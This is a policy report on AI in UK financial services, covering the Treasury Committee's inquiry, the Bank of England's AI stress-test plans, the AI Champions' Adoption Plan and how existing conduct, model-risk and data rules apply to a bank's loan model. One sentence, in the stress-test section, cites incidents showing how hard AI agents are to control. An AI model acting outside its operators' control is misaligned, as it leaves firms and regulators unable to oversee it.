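The government also claims that wider adoption of AI could add "tens of billions" of pounds to the sector. That could mean £20 billion or £90 billion, either each year or in total over several years. It could also refer to profit, revenue or the sector's contribution to national output.

Clifford's figure of £400 billion for the whole economy by 2030 offers a rough check. Finance produces about 9% of UK output, so its proportional share would be about £36 billion, which is the right order of magnitude. Finance might gain more than that, since so much of its work consists of reading, writing and calculating. But this calculation only shows that the two claims are compatible, because the £36 billion depends on the £400 billion being right.

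Any such estimate has to assume how many firms will adopt AI, how much time or money each will save, and what happens to the savings. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If AI halves a bank's cost of processing a mortgage and competition forces the bank to cut its fees, customers get much of the benefit and the bank's profits may hardly change. If a bank uses AI to win customers from another bank, the other bank loses most of what the first one gains.

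The regulators' surveys are little help in estimating the size of AI's benefits. In 2024 firms rated the benefits on a scale of one to five, and the average was slightly below medium. They expected it to rise to slightly above medium within three years. These ratings show a mildly favourable opinion, but they cannot be converted into pounds.

### The Treasury Committee's charge

The Treasury Committee began its inquiry on 3 February 2025. The inquiry's public record, *AI in financial services* (2025), shows that the MPs wrote to AI providers that September, published the replies in October, and then exchanged two rounds of letters with the Economic Secretary. They also took oral evidence, including from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

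In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

The Committee named four dangers for consumers. Banks and insurers might refuse or overcharge people for reasons that nobody could explain. Firms that used AI to tailor their products might shut out the most disadvantaged customers. People might act on unregulated financial advice from chatbots, and criminals might use AI to commit more fraud. The MPs also worried about risks to the whole financial system from cyberattacks, reliance on a few American technology companies, and AI trading systems that all sell at once.

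The regulators' own data gave some support to the first of these worries. In 2024, the AI uses that firms rated most important were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. Of the firms using AI, 81% had some method of explaining its results. The most popular method ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its predictions, so a lender can learn that income mattered more than age. That helps the lender check its model, but a general ranking does not show a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. The evidence on fraud is more mixed, because a third of respondents in 2024 were using AI to detect it.

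The Committee made three main recommendations. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their own duties. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same date. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be better prepared for a market shock caused by AI.

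### The Bank's defence

As the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" charge on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the Bank had "invested heavily in analysing the current and future risks" and would not hesitate to act when it had grounds to. The Committee published the official replies on 16 April.

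In her letter, Breeden cited the 2022 consultation, in which many respondents had seen no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. She noted that the PRA had included AI-related factors in its 2023 principles on model risk and had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and that the Bank had held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. She also pointed to the AI Consortium's work and to a taskforce of authorities and firms, apparently the one Rees co-chairs, which had published two severe but plausible cyberattack scenarios for firms to test themselves against.

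In April the Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the financial system. This was the Bank's best argument against strict new measures, because if the judgment was right, they might have slowed useful work without preventing much harm. But the Committee also warned that the risks could grow rapidly, and it asked the Bank and the FCA to look further into agents in payments and markets.

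Breeden showed that the Bank had been active, but most of the work she listed was research, discussion or monitoring, and the MPs had asked for decisions. By April the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, though its officials were gathering evidence, and the authorities had not run a stress test built around AI. "Watch closely and act when justified" is a more careful policy than "wait and see", but firms and customers might not see a difference until the authorities act.

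On 28 January, eight days after the Committee's report, ministers asked the regulators to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI and to report on it every year, much as Clifford had proposed. According to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the Bank and the PRA's answer included making AI a supervisory priority, running the next survey and publishing the Consortium's report. All three also appear in Breeden's letter to the MPs. The Bank evidently saw a single programme as the answer to both the Committee, which wanted more caution, and ministers, who wanted more growth. That is defensible, since a regulator needs good information for either purpose, but it makes it hard to tell what the Committee's criticism changed.

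Two of the three recommendations moved forward later in the year, but the stress tests have taken longer. The Treasury made its first designations in July. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, and its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November.

### What an AI stress test would simulate

In an ordinary stress test, the Bank of England describes an imaginary recession, and each bank works out how much it would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. That method works for loans but is less suited to a crisis caused by many firms' software reacting to the same news.

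A simplified example shows the danger of AI agents trading alike. Suppose twenty funds own the same shares, and each uses an AI agent that sells its holding once the price has fallen by a set amount. Each sale lowers the price by 1% of its original level. If the first agent sells after a 2% fall, the next after 4%, the next after 6%, and so on, then bad news that takes 2% off the price makes one fund sell, the fall reaches 3% and the selling stops. But if all twenty agents run on similar models and have settled on the same 2% trigger, the same news makes every fund sell and the price ends up 22% down, even though each sale may have been sensible for the fund that made it.

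To test for this, the Bank would need to examine many firms together, as it does in its system-wide exploratory scenario. Participants say how they would respond to a shock, and the Bank then works out how their combined actions would affect the market and one another. A fund manager can describe what a human trader would probably do, but may not know how an AI agent would behave in conditions it has never encountered. A convincing test would therefore have to run the agents, or good copies of them, in a simulated market.

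Breeden told MPs that the Bank was already working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when trading agents would copy one another's behaviour, and whether changing the goals that firms give their agents could reduce this copying. Before the Committee proposed AI stress tests, Breeden had discussed their value in a speech in October 2024, and Hall had done so in his evidence to the inquiry.

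By early December 2026 the authorities had announced or run several exercises that involved AI, but had not run the kind of test the MPs described. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) covers the operational exercises, which test whether services keep running. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, covers the market exercises.

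| Exercise | What it simulates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Held in October 2026 |
| Exercise for the financial authorities | Several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | Disruption involving frontier AI, and how firms restore services | Planned for 2027 |
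| System-wide exercise on private markets | A deep global recession, in which AI company valuations also fall | Under way, due to finish in 2027 |
| System-wide exercise on AI | Turmoil that AI itself causes | One option in October 2026, with no decision reported |

The private-markets exercise is the closest to a financial stress test that includes AI, but it treats AI as one of the things that lose value. It does not test what happens if firms' own AI agents make a fall worse. The 2027 resilience test will deal directly with frontier AI (the most capable models), but it will examine whether customers can still make payments and reach their accounts. Both are worth doing, but neither would show whether twenty funds would sell at once.

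The Bank had reason to begin with cyberattacks. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in the autumn that AI had been "a very big issue" for the Bank's work on cyber since the spring. In the regulators' research, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to stability than before, and cites recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. But few surveyed firms expected to let an agent execute trades within a year.

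That low figure supports the Bank's choice of priorities, but it is weaker evidence for delaying work on the market risk. The survey covered firms that chose to answer a British regulator, and prices in London also depend on foreign funds and on trading firms outside the regulators' reach. The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could amplify price swings and cash shortages. If the Bank finishes the private-markets exercise before starting one on AI, the AI results are unlikely to arrive before 2028.

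## The Adoption Plan and who has to act on it

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, published the Adoption Plan on 14 July 2026 alongside her Mansion House speech, the Chancellor's annual address to the City. More than half of its ten recommendations depend mainly on regulators or firms, which the Treasury cannot simply instruct. Reeves and the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, left office within a week of its publication.

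### How the champions wrote it

Rees and Dhawan attribute the plan's themes to engagement with "industry, regulators, and trade bodies", but do not name the organisations or explain how they gathered views. By contrast, the review by Lucy Yu, the champion for clean energy, drew on over 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 expert interviews, according to the UK government's summaries, *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026). Readers cannot check the finance plan's consultation in the same way, or tell whether the champions spoke to any consumer groups or trade unions.

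techUK certainly took part, speaking to the champions while preparing its own report on AI in finance. The report, published on 24 June with examples from members such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, called for progress on the critical third party regime. techUK's discussions with industry had also raised the idea of a common scheme for checking suppliers' AI. Both proposals are in the Adoption Plan, so companies that sell AI to banks, as well as the banks themselves, had a way to put their views to the champions.

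The champions also developed their recommendations with the government and the regulators, according to the official page for Rees and Dhawan's plan. Several of the recommendations match work that was already under way. The Mills Review had proposed a review of chatbots' financial guidance on 6 July, and the Treasury had designated its first critical third parties only days before the plan came out and opened its consultation on payment services the same day as the plan. This close collaboration makes the recommendations easier to carry out, but it also makes it hard to know which would have happened without the champions.

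### Five themes and a near-term focus

Rees and Dhawan organised the plan around five problems that firms had described to them:

- Regulatory clarity: guidance is scattered across several regulators, and smaller firms find it hard to get into the FCA's schemes for testing new products.
- The regulatory perimeter: people ask general-purpose AI tools about money without the protection they would have with an authorised firm.
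- Sovereignty and resilience: banks depend on a few global suppliers of AI and cloud computing.
- Skills and talent: risk managers, lawyers, executives and front-line staff need to understand AI, as well as engineers.
- Agentic payments: firms do not know who would be liable if an AI agent paid the wrong person or fell for a fraud.

The champions looked mostly for steps that the authorities and firms could take soon under existing law. Firms had told them they strongly preferred the current approach to a new regime for AI, and the champions asked the regulators to confirm the current approach. They confined their work on AI agents to payments, which they called a "practical proxy" for more complex systems. They asked for a review of the perimeter but deliberately proposed no new legal framework, because they thought several designs could work and the government should choose among them.

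This was a sensible choice for two part-time advisers with a first term of eight months, since a regulator can publish guidance much faster than Parliament can pass an Act. But the hardest question is whether the maker of a chatbot should need authorisation when people use the chatbot for financial advice, and this choice returned that question to the authorities that already had the power to consider it. Payments are also an imperfect proxy, because rules for identifying an agent and settling who pays for its mistakes would do little to stop twenty investment funds' agents from selling the same shares at once.

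The near-term focus has exceptions. The champions accepted that agentic payments might need legislation, and they asked for changes to the visa system.

### The ten recommendations

The table's last column shows what force each step would have if the responsible body took it. "Advisory" means a public body would produce guidance, findings or a plan without creating new legal duties, and "voluntary" means firms could choose whether to take part. CMORG is the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which firms and authorities prepare for disruption.

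| | Recommendation | Who has to act | Priority | Force of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make regulators' expectations clear and their support easier to find | FCA, PRA, ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority | High | Advisory |
| 2 | Review the financial guidance that general-purpose AI tools give, then develop a response | FCA, then the FCA and the government | High | Advisory, though new rules could follow |
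| 3 | Agree standard wording to help customers recognise regulated AI guidance | Industry | High | Voluntary |
| 4 | Speed up the critical third party regime and assess key AI and cloud providers | Treasury, with the Bank of England, PRA and FCA | High | Binding on any supplier the Treasury designates |
| 5 | Share AI incidents and near misses | Industry, perhaps through CMORG | Medium | Voluntary |
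| 6 | Set up a common scheme for checking suppliers' AI | Industry, perhaps through CMORG | Medium | Voluntary, though regulators could later rely on it |
| 7 | Persuade firms to join the Financial Services Skills Compact and invest in AI training | Treasury and the Financial Services Skills Commission | High | Voluntary |
| 8 | Explore an AI skills plan for the whole sector | Treasury, with industry | High | Advisory |
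| 9 | Make it easier to recruit AI specialists from abroad | Treasury and the Home Office | Medium | Binding if the immigration rules change |
| 10 | Build a "trust framework" for agentic payments | Industry first, with the government and regulators | High | Voluntary standards at first, with legislation possible |

The government has to lead on four of the ten recommendations (4, 7, 8 and 9), the regulators on two (1 and 2) and industry on four (3, 5, 6 and 10). The payments framework could also count as the government's, because the champions wanted to build it on a Treasury consultation, but they wrote that industry should develop the standards first. Most of the recommendations involve more than one group. For example, the Treasury can promote the Skills Compact, but only firms can pay for the training.

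Designating technology suppliers is the only recommendation that leads directly to new legal duties for companies, and those duties fall on the suppliers. Banks and insurers would face new obligations only if regulators or Parliament later went further than the champions asked.

The champions rated seven recommendations as high priority and three as medium, but did not explain how they decided. With seven rated high, the ratings would not help a regulator with limited staff decide what to do first. The champions gave a better indication of the order by describing regulatory clarity and the perimeter review as "immediate priorities", and supplier checks and skills as longer-running support for adoption.

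Three further ideas are not among the ten recommendations because they concern the whole economy. The champions suggested that the government promote AI partnerships between industry and universities, and explain how far it wants Britain to rely on foreign AI. They also suggested a taskforce to plan for AI failures that could hit finance, energy and telecoms together. As a result, although sovereignty is part of one of the plan's five themes, the ten recommendations address it only through what the critical third party regime can do about dependence on foreign suppliers.

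### No budget, deadlines or targets

The Adoption Plan includes no sums of money, delivery dates, measures of success or arrangements for reporting progress. The nearest thing to a deadline is the champions' wish that industry develop standards for checking suppliers' AI "as soon as possible". By contrast, the Mills Review recommended that the FCA launch the chatbot review within three to six months, according to Freshfields.

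Some of the recommendations are worded in a way that makes them easy to fulfil. Rees and Dhawan asked the Treasury to "explore the development of" a skills plan. Officials could do that in a few meetings without producing a plan. They also suggested cheaper and faster visas but did not propose a fee or a processing time. A more testable Adoption Plan might have asked for a certain number of banks to accept a supplier's certificate instead of using their own questionnaires, or for more small firms to get places in the FCA's testing schemes.

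The champions are advisers and cannot commit other people's money. They called their proposals a "starting point" to refine as the technology changes. Ministers set a delivery date when they accepted Clifford's proposal for sector champions, but did not do the same for the champions' own recommendations.

### What the government accepted

The government responded on the day of publication, writing on the page for Rees and Dhawan's plan that it "accepts the recommendations for government". The law firm Stevens & Bolton, however, wrote in *"AI Adoption Plan: Financial Services" report recommendations accepted by government* (2026) that the government had accepted all the recommendations. Freshfields also reported the acceptance without limiting it to the recommendations for government.

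The qualification matters because the government can only promise its own actions. The government did not list the recommendations it had in mind, but they presumably include the four it has to lead and its share of the work on chatbots and payments. Accepting these committed ministers to fairly little, because the Treasury was already designating suppliers and consulting on payments.

The government's response left the FCA, the PRA and the ICO free to decide for themselves, so the government would not break its commitments if they declined to build the joint support hub that the champions suggested.

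Nobody has the authority to accept a recommendation for the whole industry. If no bank offered to run the store of AI incidents, it would not exist, and no firm would have broken a promise. Freshfields saw an advantage for firms in this arrangement, because those that write the first standards can shape what regulators later expect of them. Early standards written by people who run the systems may well be more workable too. Customers have more reason for caution, because the firms that volunteer will probably be those that already have the best controls, and they may write standards that suit their own systems.

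### The plans for other industries

Five weeks earlier, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) had promised to "carefully consider" the other industries' ideas and said their plans were not formally part of government strategy. But it announced schemes worth more than £200 million and said the government expected the money to support those champions' leading proposals. The government accepted the finance champions' plan more firmly but offered no new money. Financial firms may still benefit from part of the June package, such as a £100 million fund for testing British AI products, because the programme behind it covers all the industries the government has singled out for growth.

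The recommendations also differ in kind. Chris Dungey, the champion for advanced manufacturing, proposed "lighthouse" factories that would show others how to use AI at full scale. Dave Hallett, for life sciences, wanted companies to pool research data. Katie Gallagher, for digital and technologies, proposed an alliance of employers and trade unions to protect entry-level jobs, and the government gave it £20 million. Sally Davies made eight recommendations for the creative industries, where worries about intellectual property hold firms back.

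These champions kept hearing that businesses did not know what to use AI for. Across the economy, 71% of firms in the government's research named this as a barrier. In finance and real estate, 81% reported unclear regulation as a significant barrier, which supports Rees and Dhawan's decision to put regulatory clarity first. The closest parallel is Shaheen Sayed's plan for professional and business services, another heavily regulated field. Sayed intends to bring regulators and firms together to recommend changes to ministers. Rees and Dhawan noted that people also take legal and tax advice from general-purpose AI tools, but did not propose joint work on the problem.

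The other champions took what Dungey and colleagues call a "pro-worker approach", and several of their proposals involve trade unions. In the finance plan, workers appear mainly as people who need training, and Rees and Dhawan called for fair access to it in every region. Although the plan is meant to speed up adoption, they did not discuss which jobs AI might remove or how firms should consult their staff about it.

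### After the change of government

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer as Prime Minister, and John Healey became Chancellor on 20 July. The government's website now labels the Adoption Plan as published under the Starmer government. The label does not mean the government has withdrawn its acceptance of the recommendations, and techUK expected the work to continue, partly because the recommendations came from independent advisers.

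Rigby, who had appointed the champions, stayed at the Treasury while they finished the plan, serving as Chief Secretary between her two spells as Economic Secretary (Alencar, 2026, *Lucy Rigby back as City minister*). In November she reappointed them to help deliver the plan, which is the best evidence that the new government still supports it.

The larger change was the abolition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, while science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 22 July 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government and found experts divided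 over the changes.

The damage to the Adoption Plan was limited because the champions gave the science department no role in the ten recommendations and named it only in their ideas for the wider economy. The partnerships with universities now seem to belong partly to the business department, which took over science, and partly to the Cabinet Office, which sets AI strategy. The proposed work on failures that spread between industries fits best in the Cabinet Office, which now also has the AI Security Institute.

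A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office directs the government's AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as its chair and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as the minister leading it. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott as the official in charge. The taskforce's stated purpose is to improve public services and promote growth. The champions had suggested a different taskforce ten days earlier, which would have mapped how an AI failure could spread from one industry to another and rehearsed the response. The Bank of England also has a separate AI Taskforce, which Rees co-chairs.

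The new ministers have talked more about safety. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither statement was about finance, and Burnham has also promised that AI will drive growth. But the champions wanted the regulators to assure firms that the present approach would last, and firms have less reason to rely on that assurance while ministers are openly considering other options.

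## Showing firms how existing rules apply to AI

In their first recommendation, the champions asked the regulators to explain jointly how existing rules apply to firms that use AI, and to make their help easier to get. At least one rule already applies to nearly every stage of a lender's AI project, but the rules come from several regulators and seldom mention AI.

### The four main sets of rules

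Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and help them pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks at results in four areas: how firms design products, whether prices are fair, whether customers understand what firms tell them, and how well firms support them afterwards. The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever AI affects prices, eligibility or messages to customers. Firms should also record what they tested and fixed, because the FCA supervises by asking for evidence.

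Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it has to show that they failed to take steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken. No senior manager has to hold a specific responsibility for AI. In practice, it usually falls to the executives in charge of operations, risk and the business that uses the system, and a firm that divides it badly may leave nobody overseeing the system. The law firm Foot Anstey reports in *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* that the FCA has consulted on three remedies: a new prescribed responsibility, an addition to existing managers' statements, or guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI.

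PRA Supervisory Statement 1/23 covers model risk management, a bank's controls against losses from wrong or misused models. The PRA expects a bank to list its models, grade them by importance, put a senior manager in charge of the whole framework, and set standards for building and testing. It also expects the bank to have each model checked by people who did not build it, and to plan for models that perform badly. The statement took effect in May 2024 and formally applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. It does not formally apply to a car finance company or a small bank without that permission. The PRA wrote it with numerical models in mind, so it is less useful for a chatbot.

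Data protection law applies to lenders of every size. A lender must have a lawful reason to use each applicant's data and must assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on decisions made by software alone. Previously a firm could make significant decisions this way only in a few situations, such as when a contract made it necessary. Now it generally can if it still lets applicants contest the result and have a person review it, and does not rely on sensitive data such as health records. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), a guide from an AI compliance company.

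### One loan model from start to finish

Suppose a large bank wants to use a machine-learning model to help decide applications for £5,000 personal loans. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default within a year. The bank will accept anyone below 6%, refuse anyone above 10% and send the rest to an underwriter, a member of staff who decides on loans.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, grades it as highly important and names an owner, probably in the lending business. It also writes a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what data the model will use, why it needs each item and what could go wrong for applicants. The model may still discriminate if ethnicity is left out, because postcode or first language may act as a proxy for ethnicity. This is hard to test directly because lenders rarely hold data on applicants' ethnicity.

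Next, the developers test the model on past borrowers whose records they kept out of the training data. Suppose there are 20,000 of them, including 1,000 with "thin" credit files, who are often young people or recent arrivals in Britain.

| | Borrowers | Defaults the model predicted | Defaults that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin credit files | 1,000 | 80 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 19,000 | 720 | 750 |
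| All borrowers | 20,000 | 800 | 800 |

The total is exactly right, and a bank that checked only the total would approve the model. But the model overstates the risk of people with thin files by 60%. Someone in that group with a true risk of 7% would score about 11%, and the software would refuse them when an underwriter should have considered the case. This harm is foreseeable under the Consumer Duty once the bank has seen the table, and arguably before, because testing by group is an obvious precaution.

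Another weakness of the test is that the bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so it cannot tell directly how many rejected applicants would have. Developers can estimate this number or have the bank lend to a small sample of borderline applicants to find out, and they need to record which they did and why.

A separate validation team then repeats the tests, tries the model on data from a recession and checks that the version going live is the one the developers tested. In this case the validators might allow the launch on condition that an underwriter sees every applicant with a thin file, whatever the score. The rules leave banks some freedom over who gives final approval. A typical arrangement looks like this:

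| Step | What the bank produces | Main source of the requirement | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Inventory entry, importance grade, named owner | SS1/23 | Model owner |
| Assess data use | Data protection impact assessment | Data protection law | The bank, on advice from its data protection officer |
| Test | Results overall and by customer group | Consumer Duty and SS1/23 | Developers and model owner |
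| Validate | Independent report with limits on use | SS1/23 | Validators who did not build the model |
| Approve | Record of the decision and its conditions | SS1/23 and Senior Managers Regime | Model risk committee, under the responsible senior manager |
| Tell customers | Privacy notice, refusal letter, route to a human review | Data protection law and Consumer Duty | Head of lending |
| Monitor | Regular outcome data and a yearly report to the board | Consumer Duty and SS1/23 | Model owner, then the board |

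Firms must tell applicants about the automated decision at the start. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, notes that firms have to give meaningful information about the logic of such decisions and their likely consequences. A useful notice would name the main kinds of information the model uses and explain that software may refuse the loan without a person seeing the application. A notice saying only that the bank "uses advanced technology" would not explain the logic or the consequences.

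Suppose the software then refuses a woman who scores 12%, mostly because she owes £4,000 on credit cards with a limit of £4,500. The bank should tell her that software made the decision, what counted most against her and how to have a person review it. If the bank has worked out that a card balance of £2,500 would have lowered her score to 8%, which would have sent her application to an underwriter, it could tell her that too. This would help her more than anything else the bank tells her, though the law does not clearly require it.

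The reviewer has to exercise real judgement. If a reviewer sees only the score, has three minutes and almost never overturns a refusal, the decision is still in substance automated. The same applies to the underwriter who handles the middle band. A bank can check this by tracking how often its staff depart from the model and whether those loans do better or worse than the model predicted.

After the launch, the bank compares predictions with defaults, counts complaints and successful challenges, and repeats the group tests. A lender with a few hundred customers can do this on a smaller scale. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains that the FCA lets smaller firms use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm.

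If the bank buys the model instead, nearly all of these duties remain, because firms stay responsible for AI that a third party supplies. Some become harder to carry out, because the supplier may not reveal its training data, or may update the model without asking and leave the bank running a version its validators have never seen. The contract therefore has to give the bank notice of changes and enough access to test them.

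Very little in this example calls for a new rule, but the bank doesn't know how much it must do to comply with the existing ones. The Consumer Duty doesn't set a figure for an acceptable gap between groups, and the Senior Managers Regime doesn't list steps that would protect the executive who approved the model. Large banks can pay lawyers and validators to make a defensible guess, but a small lender may decide that AI isn't worth the effort.

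### Testing with the regulator's help

The FCA offers practical help through its AI Lab, which it opened in October 2024. Two of the lab's schemes let firms try out AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA built with Nvidia, gives firms at an early stage computing power, data and technical support to experiment away from real customers. AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to use a system in the market. The FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, work with these firms on managing risk and on monitoring the system once it is live.

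Firms apply for Live Testing, and the FCA chooses among them. In its feedback statement, the FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms and said it might take more, depending on the range of uses firms proposed and how well the firms represented the sector. Applications for the first group closed in September 2025, and work began the next month. The second group started testing in April 2026.

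Seven firms joined the first group and eight joined the second, the FCA (2026) announced during UK FinTech Week. The second group's projects include investment support, credit score insights for consumers, money laundering checks and agentic payments. Small companies such as Snorkl and Coadjute have won places, but seven of the 15 went to Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, NatWest, Santander and UBS, with Lloyds taking two through Scottish Widows. Dhawan's employer has therefore done well out of the scheme that he and Rees want to open up. Wider access would mostly benefit its competitors, so self-interest is not much of a concern with this recommendation.

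There is little evidence yet that the scheme works. The FCA will finish testing with the second group by the end of 2026 and has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders can see who took part but not whether any firm changed or abandoned a system because of what it learned, which would be the best sign of success. There is more evidence of demand, as applications to two of the FCA's older services for new products, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, rose by 49% in a year.

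### Scattered guidance and a proposed hub

Rees and Dhawan praised these schemes but complained that most firms, especially smaller ones, cannot get into them. Only 14 companies have been through Live Testing or are in it now, while the FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms. No scheme that gives each firm individual attention could grow to that size, so the schemes' value to other firms depends on how much the FCA publishes about what it learns.

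They also complained that guidance was scattered. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material relevant to AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate, legal tools and audience. The bank in the loan example would need the FCA's pages for the Consumer Duty, the PRA's for model validation and the ICO's for automated decisions, and would have to work out alone how they fit together. Private guides help, but they go out of date. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, by the law firm Kennedys, tells firms to follow the old law on automated decisions until the new provisions begin. Those provisions began in February, but a compliance officer who finds the guide through a search engine may not realise this.

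The champions proposed a single, authoritative source of guidance across the regulators, with workshops on the areas that firms find uncertain. They also floated a "Financial Services AI adoption Support Hub", which would give firms access to supervisors and specialists, for example when they plan something new and important, and provide an information portal with details of current initiatives.

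The portal would be cheap, but it could easily become a page of links. To be useful, it would need to set out in one place what all the regulators expect for common uses of AI, such as the loan model. Officials from different organisations would have to agree on the text, which is slow, and someone would have to be responsible for correcting it when the law changes.

Access to experts would be more useful to firms but would take far more resources to provide, because specialists who answer a lender's questions have less time for supervision. A firm may also hesitate to describe a doubtful system to the body that could fine it. Regulators will be wary of giving an answer that the firm later uses as a defence. The hub would need a clear rule on whether a firm can rely on the answers it gets.

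The idea has a precedent in the AI and Digital Hub, which the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum ran as a pilot from 2024. The hub let innovators put a question to several regulators at once. But the PRA does not belong to the forum, so a revived hub would not cover the rules on model risk unless the PRA took part.

Rees and Dhawan wrote only that it "may be helpful" to consider such a hub. Regulators could hold a workshop, improve their websites and fairly claim to have carried out recommendation 1.

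The FCA has since made some progress on its own. In November 2026 it launched a platform that collects real examples of AI use across the industry to help firms spot trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). That could keep a small insurer from developing from scratch what another has already built. But the platform is one regulator's resource, and an insurer that learns a competitor uses AI to read claims forms still would not know what the ICO or the PRA would expect if it did the same.

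### What the FCA published in the autumn

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, the guidance it had promised after the Treasury Committee's report. The FCA took its examples from its supervision of firms, talks with industry and the AI Lab, including both of the Lab's testing schemes, so some lessons from Live Testing have reached other firms before the formal evaluation. It had also gathered views through the AI Input Zone, an online consultation it reopened in May to ask what good use of AI looks like (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

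The examples cover three areas, according to a Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026): the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They deal with testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for a service to fail, and they add no new requirements, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). A bank that had run the group test in the loan example and had a plan for its supplier's model failing would have little reason to worry about the examples or the warning.

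Trade press coverage was harsher. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and was ready to follow up with supervision and enforcement. That number does not show how serious the failings were. A missing entry in a list of models and a system that wrongly refuses thousands of loans could both count as failings, and the FCA's own title uses the phrase "areas for improvement". Judging how common failings are would also require knowing how many firms the FCA looked at and how it picked them.

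Closer supervision seems likely. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to have evidence ready, because scrutiny was set to increase. The examples create no new duties, but they can still affect how supervisors treat a firm. A supervisor who finds a lender doing what the FCA described in October as poor practice will ask why nobody at the firm had read the description, and the senior manager in charge will struggle to show that they took reasonable steps.

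After the examples, the FCA published its expectations for AI agents on 24 November. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, highlighted the warning that firms must communicate transparently with customers. The FCA addressed the statement to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, a wider audience than its rulebook usually has.

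### Whether the MPs got their guidance

The MPs had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA delivered it ten weeks early, and two of the three areas it covered, consumer protection and the duties of senior managers, were the ones the MPs had named. Its examples from real firms are also more practical than a restatement of the Consumer Duty would have been.

The examples are less clearly comprehensive, and a lender whose system resembles neither the good example nor the poor one still has to judge for itself. Informed readers have disagreed about how much the document helps. Latham & Watkins drew a list of action points from it, whereas Rundle (2026) argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy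 Broadstone, welcomed the findings in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, but thought that insurers would have to work out different controls for different uses.

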